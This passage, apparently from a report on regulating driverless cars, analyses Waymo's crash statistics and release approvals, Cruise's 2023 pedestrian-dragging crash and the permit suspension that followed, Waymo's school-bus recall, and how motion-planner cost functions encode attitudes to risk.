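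Empty driving also adds traffic, as Teoh and colleagues point out. Waymo replies that overall traffic would have to grow by more than 80 percent before total crashes increased. That calculation is wrong because the result depends on how many of Waymo's miles replace human driving. Waymo's fleet has 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so it leaves the total number of injury crashes unchanged if about 18 percent of its miles replace human driving. If the share is lower, it adds injury crashes, even if overall traffic grows by only 1 percent. The share is probably well over 18 percent, but Waymo's figures do not measure it.

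*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete. Quartz (2026) reports that the vehicles drive only on city roads mapped in advance. This does not make the comparison unfair, because Waymo's benchmark covers the same kinds of roads, but the figures provide little evidence of how the vehicles would perform in snow, on rural highways or in new cities.

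The statistics also exclude crashes that a Waymo contributes to without contact, such as when it swerves and two other cars collide while avoiding it. Waymo leaves these crashes out because police data on human drivers omit them too. Dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone, such as driving past a stopped school bus, does not appear in injury statistics either.

### Approving a software release

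Waymo keeps replacing its software, but crash records cover only versions that have already been on the road. Its crash totals combine every version since the service began. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that recent versions have driven most of the miles. Its vehicles drove more than 90 million of those miles in the first half of 2026.

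Waymo decides separately whether to approve each new version. It tests the version against twelve acceptance criteria, which cover the vehicle's hardware, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. One criterion is how well the software avoids collisions in simulation compared with Waymo's model of an attentive driver. Waymo then explains in a safety case why passing the criteria amounts to an absence of unreasonable risk. It uses its crash statistics to check afterwards whether this approval process works, and says explicitly that they do not establish whether a version is "safe enough".

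Outsiders can verify much more about the crashes than about the approvals.

| Waymo's information | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|
| List of crashes | Match it to federal reports |
| Serious injuries | Request the same police reports |
| Human benchmark | Recalculate it from public data |
| Miles driven | Read totals by city and map square, which come from Waymo |
| Release criteria | Read what they cover, but not the pass marks |
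| Results for each release | Nothing, because Waymo does not publish them |

Waymo decides how much risk to accept when it sets the pass marks for a new version. A criterion might let the new version be slightly worse around cyclists if it is much better at intersections, or it might forbid any decline. Both policies could produce the same crash totals for years.

Crash statistics would reveal some bad software releases quickly. At Waymo's present mileage, its vehicles have two or three injury crashes a week. If a new version doubled that rate, the increase would typically be distinguishable from chance after about two weeks. Serious injuries are so rare that a doubling would take about two years to detect, and by then Waymo would have replaced the software many times.

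## Cruise: a permit suspended after one crash

In October 2023, California took Cruise's driverless cars off its roads without waiting for crash statistics. It based the decision on a single crash, which another driver had started, and on what Cruise had told officials about it. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had been charging for driverless rides in San Francisco since June 2022.

### Nine seconds at Fifth and Market

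Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why the crash happened and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the state, but many of Exponent's technical passages were blacked out.

On the evening of 2 October, a Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

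| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +1.8 | It stops, then moves off again almost at once |
| +5.8 | It detects a mismatch in its wheel speeds and begins an emergency stop |
| +8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

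The car's software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, but it did not plan for a collision between them. To stop in time, the car would have had to start braking the moment she landed. People usually need at least 1.1 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Braking a little earlier might have made the impact less severe, though Exponent did not work out by how much.

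The dragging had a different cause. Just before the impact, the car's laser scanners detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software lost track of her position. The software then classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop, as it would have after a frontal impact. The car was already in that lane, but the software did not recognize this because of an error in its map. One of the car's cameras had her legs in view the whole time. Exponent thought that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

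Pulling over is often sensible, because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. But the decision is harder when the software may be wrong about where a person is. Suppose staying put has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing another serious injury, and driving on with someone under the car is certain to cause one. The car should then pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. A car that acts on the most likely explanation would pull over even if that chance were 1 in 10.

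### What Cruise told officials

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. That day the company met the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving vehicles. The DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention any further movement. The department learned of that movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

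Cruise employees remembered the meeting differently. Many said they had played the full 45-second video, despite a poor internet connection, and had planned to let it "speak for itself". A forensic review could not determine which video the DMV saw, but Cruise's leaders conceded that nobody had verbally explained the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel, which was working for Cruise and General Motors, concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. It had read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, none of them regulators. Some evidence supports its conclusion. Cruise showed the full video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials that same day and discussed the dragging with them. It also sent the video to NHTSA.

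Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which settled the matter in September 2024, records that Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day and ten-day crash reports, even though NHTSA explicitly asks for "post-crash details" on the form.

### Two grounds for suspension

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, citing both danger and misrepresentation.

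The California DMV could suspend Cruise's commercial permit if the vehicles were "not safe for the public's operation". It reasoned that the second movement had increased the risk of further injury, and that Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved. For the testing permit, its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites a rule against "an unreasonable risk to the public".

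The rules allow the department to suspend a permit if a manufacturer has misrepresented safety information about its technology. The department argued that Cruise's omission had hindered it from assessing the vehicles promptly, and that this itself put the public at risk.

The order contains no crash rate, human benchmark or maximum level of risk. It took effect immediately, without a hearing, although the DMV had already had the full video for 11 days. If the danger was that urgent, it is hard to see why the department waited, unless it needed the time to understand what had gone wrong.

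Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. To get the permits back, it had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies. It could still test with a safety driver on board.

### One collision every 10 million to 100 million miles

Cruise was estimating the danger itself when the DMV suspended its permit, using driving records and simulations to see how often the same fault might recur. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which it submitted to NHTSA in November, gives an estimate of one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise reached that figure on 26 October, two days after the suspension, and paused its driverless fleet nationwide the same day. It later recalled the software on all 950 vehicles. By early November it had an update that would have kept the car stationary.

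The crash is some evidence about where in that range the true rate lies. Quinn Emanuel put Cruise's total driving at just over 5 million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 39 percent if the true rate is one per 10 million miles, and about 5 percent if it is one per 100 million. The higher rate therefore fits what happened better, although people investigate a fault because it has occurred, which makes any fault look more common than it is.

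If the invented fleet had the same fault as Cruise's cars, it would have between 1 and 10 of these collisions a year over its 100 million miles. Suppose that in one out of ten of them, the dragging kills someone who would otherwise have lived.

| | One per 100 million miles | One per 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Extra deaths a year | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Fleet's total deaths a year | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Human drivers' deaths a year | 1.2 | 1.2 |
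| Positive risk balance | Passes | Fails |
| Most a fix could cost under cost-benefit analysis | $1.4 million a year | $14 million a year |
| Most it could cost at a disproportion factor of 2 | $2.8 million a year | $28 million a year |

On these figures, the fleet stops being safer than human drivers if the fault recurs more than once every 17 million miles. Cruise's estimate ranges from well below to well above that distance, so even a regulator who accepted it could not have used it to decide whether the fleet had a positive risk balance.

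At either end of the range, cost-benefit analysis and the Australian duty would both have required the company to install a cheap software fix. Neither gives a clear reason to ban the fleet once the company has installed the fix.

Tests of behaviour are much stricter. A careful and competent driver does not drive on after running someone over, so the car would fail the British and UN standard however rarely the situation arose. It would also fail the EU's scenario test if the manufacturer treated the moments after a collision as a separate scenario. Under American defect law, too, a court can find even a very small number of injuries unreasonable. But all these tests apply to the software, not to whether a company leaves the worst part of a crash out of its account, and the update might have satisfied them within weeks.

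### The penalties and the end of the robotaxis

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which separately regulates robotaxis as a passenger service, fined Cruise $112,500 in June 2024. Claims Journal (2024) reports that this was the maximum fine, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise had withheld information. That September, Cruise settled with NHTSA for $1.5 million. By then, the company had reviewed its older crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

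In November 2024 Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California reported that the company accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Cruise complied with the terms. This admission goes further than Quinn Emanuel's finding ten months earlier, but it concerns the federal report and does not settle what happened in the meeting with the DMV.

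All three fines were for information Cruise had left out, not for the dragging itself. They totaled about $2.1 million, compared with the $8 million Cruise paid the injured woman, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

Losing the permits mattered far more. The chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24 percent of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). Cruise never regained permission to drive in California without a person on board. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024 and kept the technology for its driver-assistance system.

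NHTSA's settlement required Cruise to report its safety metrics every 90 days, including the thresholds at which it would expand or cut back its service. These reports would have given the agency an unusual view of how a company decides what risk to accept. But Cruise had ceased operations by January 2025, when NHTSA closed a separate investigation into how Cruise vehicles behaved around pedestrians (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

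### Did the regulator overreact?

The suspension was arguably too harsh. A human driver in a Nissan caused the first collision, most people in the Cruise car's position would probably have hit the woman too, and the fault that followed was rare and quick to fix. Cruise's fleet was also small. If it drove a million miles a month, another month on the road would have led to between 0.01 and 0.1 more collisions of this kind, on average. If regulators shut down every fleet after one terrible crash, they would lose any lives those fleets might save.

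However, the DMV did not have the recall estimate on 24 October, and would have had to take it from the company whose account it had just found incomplete. This changes the calculation even if no crash rate changes. Suppose a regulator accepts the invented fleet on the company's evidence that it causes 0.6 deaths a year. The regulator then discovers an omission, and now sees a 1 in 5 chance that the evidence hides other problems and that the true figure is 4. The expected number of deaths becomes

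0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.28

Human drivers would cause 1.2, so the fleet no longer has a positive risk balance. A software update cannot fix this, because the doubt is about the evidence, not the fault. Cruise talked about rebuilding trust, but Stanford CIS (2024) objected that being trusted differs from being trustworthy, and that Cruise should ask what it must do to earn trust.

Later events support the DMV's suspicion, but they cannot justify a decision it made before they happened. NHTSA's closing review found five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, three of them with injuries. Quinn Emanuel's report describes the October crash as the first pedestrian injury in the company's history. The two counts may differ because they cover different periods or kinds of driving, but a regulator would want to know the reason.

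On balance the suspension was defensible, and Cruise's misrepresentation is a better reason for it than the danger. The danger alone justified keeping the cars off the road, or putting a safety driver back in them, until Cruise had fixed the software. Because Cruise had also left out information, regulators were justified in asking for more than a software fix.

Because the DMV cited both grounds at once, nobody can tell whether Cruise would have kept its permits if on 3 October it had described the dragging. That weakened the lesson, since a company that expects to lose its permit either way has less reason to be candid. The department had also stopped another developer, Pony.ai, from driverless testing after one of its vehicles hit a road divider and a traffic sign in 2021. By late 2022, Pony.ai had permission to test again with a safety driver.

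### California's new rules

In 2023, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). So when Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews that August, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50 percent cut in the fleet.

The DMV formally proposed new rules in April 2025 and, after two rounds of changes, adopted them on 28 April 2026. It can now order a company to run fewer cars, avoid certain areas, hours or weather, or put a person back on board. With these powers, it could have contained the danger from Cruise's fault without stopping the whole service.

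Companies must also submit a description of a safety case, which the California DMV may show to outside experts. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the department can demand any further information it needs to assess a vehicle's safety. Companies with commercial permits must now send the state their crash reports and mileage, so outsiders may eventually be able to calculate crash rates for companies besides Waymo.

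A developer of ordinary-sized cars must complete 50,000 test miles before it can move from one permit to the next. That much testing would reveal clumsy driving but not a rare fault like Cruise's. Even if such a fault caused one collision every 10 million miles, the chance of a collision in 50,000 miles would be about 1 in 200. The safety case, which the company writes, has to cover these faults.

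Police can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer has 72 hours to pass the notice on to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may learn of a violation only if the manufacturer reports it.

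## Waymo and school buses: a recall under review

Cruise lost its California permits after one severe injury. Waymo has kept its robotaxis running through more than a year of federal investigation into cars that illegally passed stopped school buses. Nobody has reported an injury from those passes, and Waymo's favourable crash statistics do not include them.

When an American school bus stops for children, its red lights flash and a folding stop sign, called a stop arm, swings out from its side. Texas law requires other drivers to stop and wait.

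### From one video to a recall

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off, and continued down the other side. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. In its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency estimated that the investigation covered 2,000 cars. Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

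The news from Atlanta led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check the cameras on its buses. No bus driver had reported a problem, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but by mid-November the district had found 19 illegal passes. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one in which a Waymo stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded six violations.

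Waymo wrote to the Austin school district on 5 November that a software update had resolved the issue. On 20 November the district replied that five violations had occurred since that letter. Some of them may have involved the old software, because the update did not reach every car until 17 November. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo refused.

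Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, then emailed Waymo (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025) to ask whether it would stop operating during those hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall. On 1 December, after the update, another Waymo passed an Austin bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute, according to the district's letter quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

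Waymo announced a recall four days later. It said that its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, covers 3,067 driving systems and lists no collisions and 12 citations related to the fault. The recall required no further work on the cars, because Waymo owned all of them and had already updated them.

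### A rule for keeping out of the way

Waymo designs its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include city buses and school buses. According to the recall report, this feature caused no illegal passes until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a stopped school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road. The fix prioritizes waiting for the bus over keeping out of its way.

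The engineers who changed the prediction software may have had no reason to think about school buses. A later change to another part of the system could bring the fault back in the same way, unless Waymo tests for it in every release.

The cause given in the recall filing may not explain every violation. The August software release reached most cars in mid-September, and Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. But Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the 19 passes to between 19 August and 14 November, so some may have happened before most cars had the faulty software. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, which leaves at least seven of Austin's 19 passes unaccounted for. Those may have had another cause, or Waymo may not have received citations for them. Waymo also explained the Atlanta incident differently, saying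 the car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign (*Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*).

### A wrong answer from Michigan

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot order a recall, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

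The recall could not have prevented this, because the car had no reason to keep waiting once a remote worker told it that the signals were off. It would be safer for the car to wait whenever its cameras suggest flashing lights, whatever the remote worker answers, since a mistaken wait would delay passengers by only a minute or two.

Five human drivers passed the same bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo moved, so an ADS that learned from those drivers would have learned to do the same.

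By mid-January Austin had counted 24 violations. The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January and is still looking for the probable cause. NHTSA is separately investigating a January crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and no school bus was involved.

### The recall query

NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026 to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 cars and replaces the first investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The agency marked the total as confidential, so the public cannot tell how many incidents followed the fix.

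The total is probably well above the number that school districts have published. Most of the violations came after the fix, so if NHTSA counted all 19 of Austin's early ones, at least 20 more followed. Austin had recorded only about five of those by mid-January. The others must have happened later or in other cities, or come from Waymo's own records. NHTSA's definition is also broad enough to include passing a bus that is just starting to extend its stop arm.

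The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. Most cars had the faulty release for about two months, while the period since then includes most of a year. If there had been 40 incidents in those two months and 60 in the next eight months of school, for example, the monthly rate would have fallen from 20 to 7.5. The rate per mile would have fallen further, because Waymo's fleet was driving more.

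Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is good evidence that violations became less frequent. If Austin's cameras had been catching an average of one violation a month, the chance of none in five months of school would be less than 1 percent. But this inference holds only if the district has kept checking its footage and sending tickets. We also can't tell from the lack of citations whether the software improved, the remote workers improved, or Waymo routed its cars away from buses.

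A recall query is not a finding that the fix failed, though it can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall.

### How to check a fix

In early December 2025, the Austin school district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed.

A test this short could not have shown that the problem was solved. If the cars had approached the buses 200 times, software that failed once in every 1,000 encounters would still have had an 82 percent chance of making no mistakes. As in the earlier sensor example, ruling out that failure rate would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure, and they would have to include the hills, junctions, low sun and obstructed views that a parking lot lacks.

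NHTSA asked for much more in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December. It wanted to know how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would let it calculate a rate of violations. For each incident, it requested the software version, an explanation of the car's decision, and video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until 30 seconds after it. With the video, it required a reconstruction showing the car's planned path and the movements the car had predicted for other road users.

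The agency also asked about the remote workers' role, more than a month before the wrong answer from Michigan. It requested every relevant test, the measures Waymo used to judge the results, and all related design changes made since March 2020 or planned for the next 120 days. Waymo had until 20 January to respond. Failing to answer fully could cost it up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million.

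With these records, NHTSA could sort the incidents by software version and cause. If the cars no longer drove on to clear the road but still acted on wrong answers from remote workers, the recall would have fixed the defect described in the filing but not ended the violations.

Outsiders have far less information. Waymo can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential, in which case it must also provide a redacted public version. The recall report describes the fault and the remedy but includes no test results. Most of what the public knows about individual violations comes from the cameras on Austin's buses. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports in Atlanta depend on someone happening to see the car. The same violations could go unrecorded in a city without bus cameras.

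Waymo did its own monitoring, and its engineers found the fault in October while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing buses with the stop arm out. That wording suggests the company already knew of some such passes before the August release, but it has not published the earlier rate.

### Are human drivers any better?

Human drivers often break this law. Cameras on all 519 of Austin's school buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the current enforcement programme.

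Waymo's cars committed 24 violations in roughly half a school year, or about 0.7 percent of the roughly 3,500 that all drivers together would have committed in that time. They broke the law more often than other drivers only if they made up less than 0.7 percent of the traffic that met Austin's buses. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers, which on these figures would put its share of that traffic at about 0.07 percent.

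Koopman notes that Waymo says it was better than human drivers from the start. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report does not give the figures. NHTSA requested the number of bus encounters, and publishing it could settle whether Waymo is right.

People also respond to tickets, and Koopman puts the share of Austin drivers who reoffend at only 2 percent. By contrast, an assistant chief of the district's police told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because a ticketed person may not meet another school bus for weeks, while Waymo's fleet meets them every school day. But one software update can correct every car at once, so a company has less excuse than human drivers do for repeated violations.

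### Judging a violation that hurts nobody

Austin and Atlanta had counted 30 passes by mid-January. Nobody was hurt, but 30 passes are too few to show that passing a school bus is safe. With 95 percent confidence, they rule out only a chance of injury above about 10 percent per pass. Waymo argues that its cars could still use their sensors to detect and avoid people while passing, which may make its violations less dangerous than those of distracted drivers. But a child who steps out from behind a bus may leave a car too little time to stop.

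Suppose the invented fleet illegally passes 1,000 stopped buses a year, and 1 pass in 100,000 kills a child. The violations then add 0.01 deaths a year to the fleet's 0.6. Human drivers would cause 1.2, so the fleet easily keeps its positive risk balance. It would lose that balance only if more than about 1 pass in 1,700 were fatal. If human drivers' passes were that deadly, Austin's 7,000 would kill about four children a year in one school district, so the real chance is almost certainly much lower.

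At $14 million a life, preventing the violations is worth $140,000 a year. The table compares three ways to do so, with invented costs.

| Measure | Cost per year | Positive risk balance | Cost-benefit analysis | Australian duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fix | $50,000 | Not required | Required | Required |
| Routing cars away from buses | $500,000 | Not required | Not required | Required at a factor of 3.6 or more |
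| Stopping at school hours | $10 million | Not required | Not required | Required only at a factor of 72 or more |

Stopping at school hours could even increase deaths. The Austin district's hours cover about a third of the day, so over 180 school days the hypothetical fleet would drive about 17 million fewer miles a year. If people drove those miles instead, they would cause about 0.1 more deaths than the fleet, ten times as many as stopping would prevent. Stopping would save lives overall only if more than 1 in 10,000 passes were fatal.

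This is a strong argument against a permanent ban, but the district asked for a pause until Waymo had a working fix. The calculation also trades the safety of children at bus stops for that of everyone else on the road, a kind of risk transfer that Koopman and Widen object to. Waymo also had other options, such as the ones Koopman mentions of putting safety drivers in the cars or using apps that track school buses to avoid them.

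Waymo has accepted temporary limits in response to other safety problems. In 2026 it restricted freeway driving while it looked for the cause of a problem around construction zones (Waymo, 2026). It also tightened its weather limits after finding that its cars might drive into floodwater, according to NHTSA (2026). Under the Australian duty, a regulator could cite these decisions as evidence that temporary limits are reasonably practicable, although suspending service during the school run would cost Waymo more than avoiding a few freeways.

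As in the Cruise case, a test of behaviour is stricter. A car that often fails to wait for a school bus falls below the British standard, even if most drivers around it do the same. The EU's scenario test would give the same result if stopped school buses were a separate scenario and Koopman's estimate were right.

### What the regulators did

NHTSA also judged the behaviour rather than the fleet's overall record. It opened its first investigation after a single incident with no injuries, and Waymo reported the violations as a safety defect even though no collision had occurred. This approach fits the court ruling on General Motors' carburettors.

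The agency was much less strict about what happened in the meantime. It asked Waymo whether it would stop operating during school hours, but the company refused and its cars kept running. Nearly eleven months passed between the recall and the query into whether the recall had worked.

Koopman argues that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, while Texas took no visible action against Waymo. He suggests penalty points for automated vehicles, with enough points forcing a company to stop driving or to exclude certain conditions from its operational design domain (ODD). The points would have to be adjusted for mileage, or any fleet would lose its licence simply by growing. But a fleet that shares the same software does resemble a single driver in an important way, because a fault found in one car is probably present in all of them.

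California's new rules would let its regulator order the kind of pause that the Austin district could only ask for.

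## Writing a risk attitude into a driving policy

Waymo's cars drove past school buses because their software put keeping out of a bus's way ahead of waiting for it. Driving software has to resolve conflicts like this many times a second. The part that resolves them, which engineers call the driving policy, chooses the vehicle's speed and path.

In a common design, the driving policy includes a motion planner, which generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and gives each one a cost:

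cost = *a* × risk + *b* × lost progress + *c* × discomfort

The car follows the path with the lowest score for a moment, and then the planner starts again. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* express a risk attitude, even if the engineers chose them only to make the car drive smoothly.

### Putting numbers on bad events

*Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2015), a Google patent, describes a car stopped behind a large truck that hides a traffic light. The car could see the light better from the left lane, but moving there is slightly dangerous. The patent's method multiplies the harm value of each bad event by its probability and adds up the results.

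| Possible bad event | Harm value | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses its present view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses its present view | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
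| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The penalties for changing lanes come to 8 if the car is going straight on and 58 if it has to turn right. In one version of the example, changing lanes raises the chance of reading the light correctly from 60 to 90 percent. The inventors value that improvement at 45, so the car should change lanes if it is going straight on but not if it is turning right. The four possible collisions contribute only 6.5 in total, so the decision depends mainly on the inconvenience of a spoiled turn.

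Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, uses this patent to argue that the ethics of automated driving mostly concerns small, uncertain risks, not choosing whom to kill in an unavoidable crash. He stresses that the harm values are only examples, but they rate hitting a pedestrian as only 2,000 times as bad as disrupting a turn, which shows how easily such a list can imply strange trade-offs.

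Official figures could replace the invented ones. When Goodall wrote, the U.S. Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $9.4 million and an hour of travel time at $13.30. If a spoiled turn delays one passenger by five minutes, the lost time is worth $1.11. If one in ten pedestrian collisions is fatal, a collision is about 850,000 times as bad as a spoiled turn, counting only deaths.

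Goodall likes this method because investigators could retrace the calculation after a crash and adjust the values. But minimising total harm can shift risk from one group of road users to another. He describes another patent, in which a car between a large truck and a small car moves towards the small car because hitting it would do less damage. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without either group having been consulted.

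### A planner that spreads risk

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, the Munich researchers Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) tried to build fairness into the cost function itself. For every candidate path, their algorithm calculates a separate risk for each person near the car, again as probability times harm. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and is the chance of a serious injury, estimated from American crash records. It depends mainly on how much a collision changes the person's speed. When a 2,000 kg car hits an 80 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by 96 percent of the speed at which they meet, and the car's by 4 percent. The researchers left out property damage, age and sex, in line with the German Ethics Commission's rules.

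They then combined four terms into one risk cost.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Total risk | The average risk to everyone nearby |
| Equality | The average difference in risk between any two people |
| Worst-off | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | A deduction for risk to people who helped create the danger |

These terms can conflict. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. Suppose that passing close to the cyclist carries a risk of 1 in a million for the car's passenger and 5 in a million for the cyclist, while passing close to the truck carries 4 in a million for each. The total-risk term is lower near the cyclist, where the average risk is 3 in a million instead of 4, but the equality term is lower near the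 truck, where the difference between the two risks is 0 instead of 4. If the two terms have equal weight and nothing else matters, they add up to 7 near the cyclist and 4 near the truck, so the car moves towards the truck.

The equality term can also lead the planner to choose a path that helps nobody. A third path might leave the cyclist's risk at 5 and raise the passenger's to 5. Its cost would be 5, so the planner would choose it over the path near the cyclist. Philosophers call this levelling down. In this example, the planner avoids it only if equality has less than half the weight of total risk.

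The worst-off term uses the size of a possible harm but does not include its probability. That harm might be 0.5 while the risks in the other terms are a few millionths, so the worst-off term can have far more influence even when the weights are equal. Geisslinger and colleagues shrink this term by raising it to a power, and the choice of power is also part of the risk attitude.

The responsibility term gives less weight to someone who breaks a traffic rule, and slightly less to anyone in a motor vehicle, because heavy, fast vehicles make the road more dangerous. A responsibility of 0.5 would remove half of a jaywalker's risk from the total-risk term. The researchers concede that software cannot reliably distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger. A child who chases a ball into the road is an even harder case, because the child breaks the rule but hardly deserves less protection.

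The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk for each manoeuvre. It chooses a path that exceeds this limit only if it has no acceptable alternative, and it then ignores progress and comfort. For example, if overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the limit, the car stays behind them. The limit cannot be zero, or the car would never move.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the fair planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, giving equal weight to each of the terms they used. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own vehicle, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks, the car's own risk was similar under the fair and selfish planners, but the risk to other people was much lower under the fair planner, especially for pedestrians and cyclists.

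The simulated crashes gave weaker support, because pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm under the fair planner as under the selfish one. The researchers attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

The team did not say what the weights or the limit should be, and thought society should agree on them. A follow-up, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), made a first attempt to derive a limit by comparing automated vehicles with other kinds of transport. Lower limits reduced risk in simulation, which shows that the setting works but not which limit is right. Geisslinger's dissertation derived weights from an experiment on people's preferences. Like the surveys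 of public attitudes, this experiment is evidence only of social acceptance.

### Whose risk the car reduces

The Munich planner uses only the car's own estimates of risk. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that other road users may know much less than the car does. A car overtaking through someone's blind spot can detect that it has room to cut in, but the other driver may not know it is there. Their planner therefore also estimates how well other drivers can predict the car's movements, and calculates a second set of risks from those drivers' point of view.

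The researchers compared three versions of the planner. The egoistic version minimised the risk from the car's point of view, the altruistic version minimised it from everyone else's, and the collective version minimised the average of the two. All three were also designed to make progress along the route. The researchers ran them in 683 scenarios, most at T-junctions and the rest on motorways or where lanes merge.

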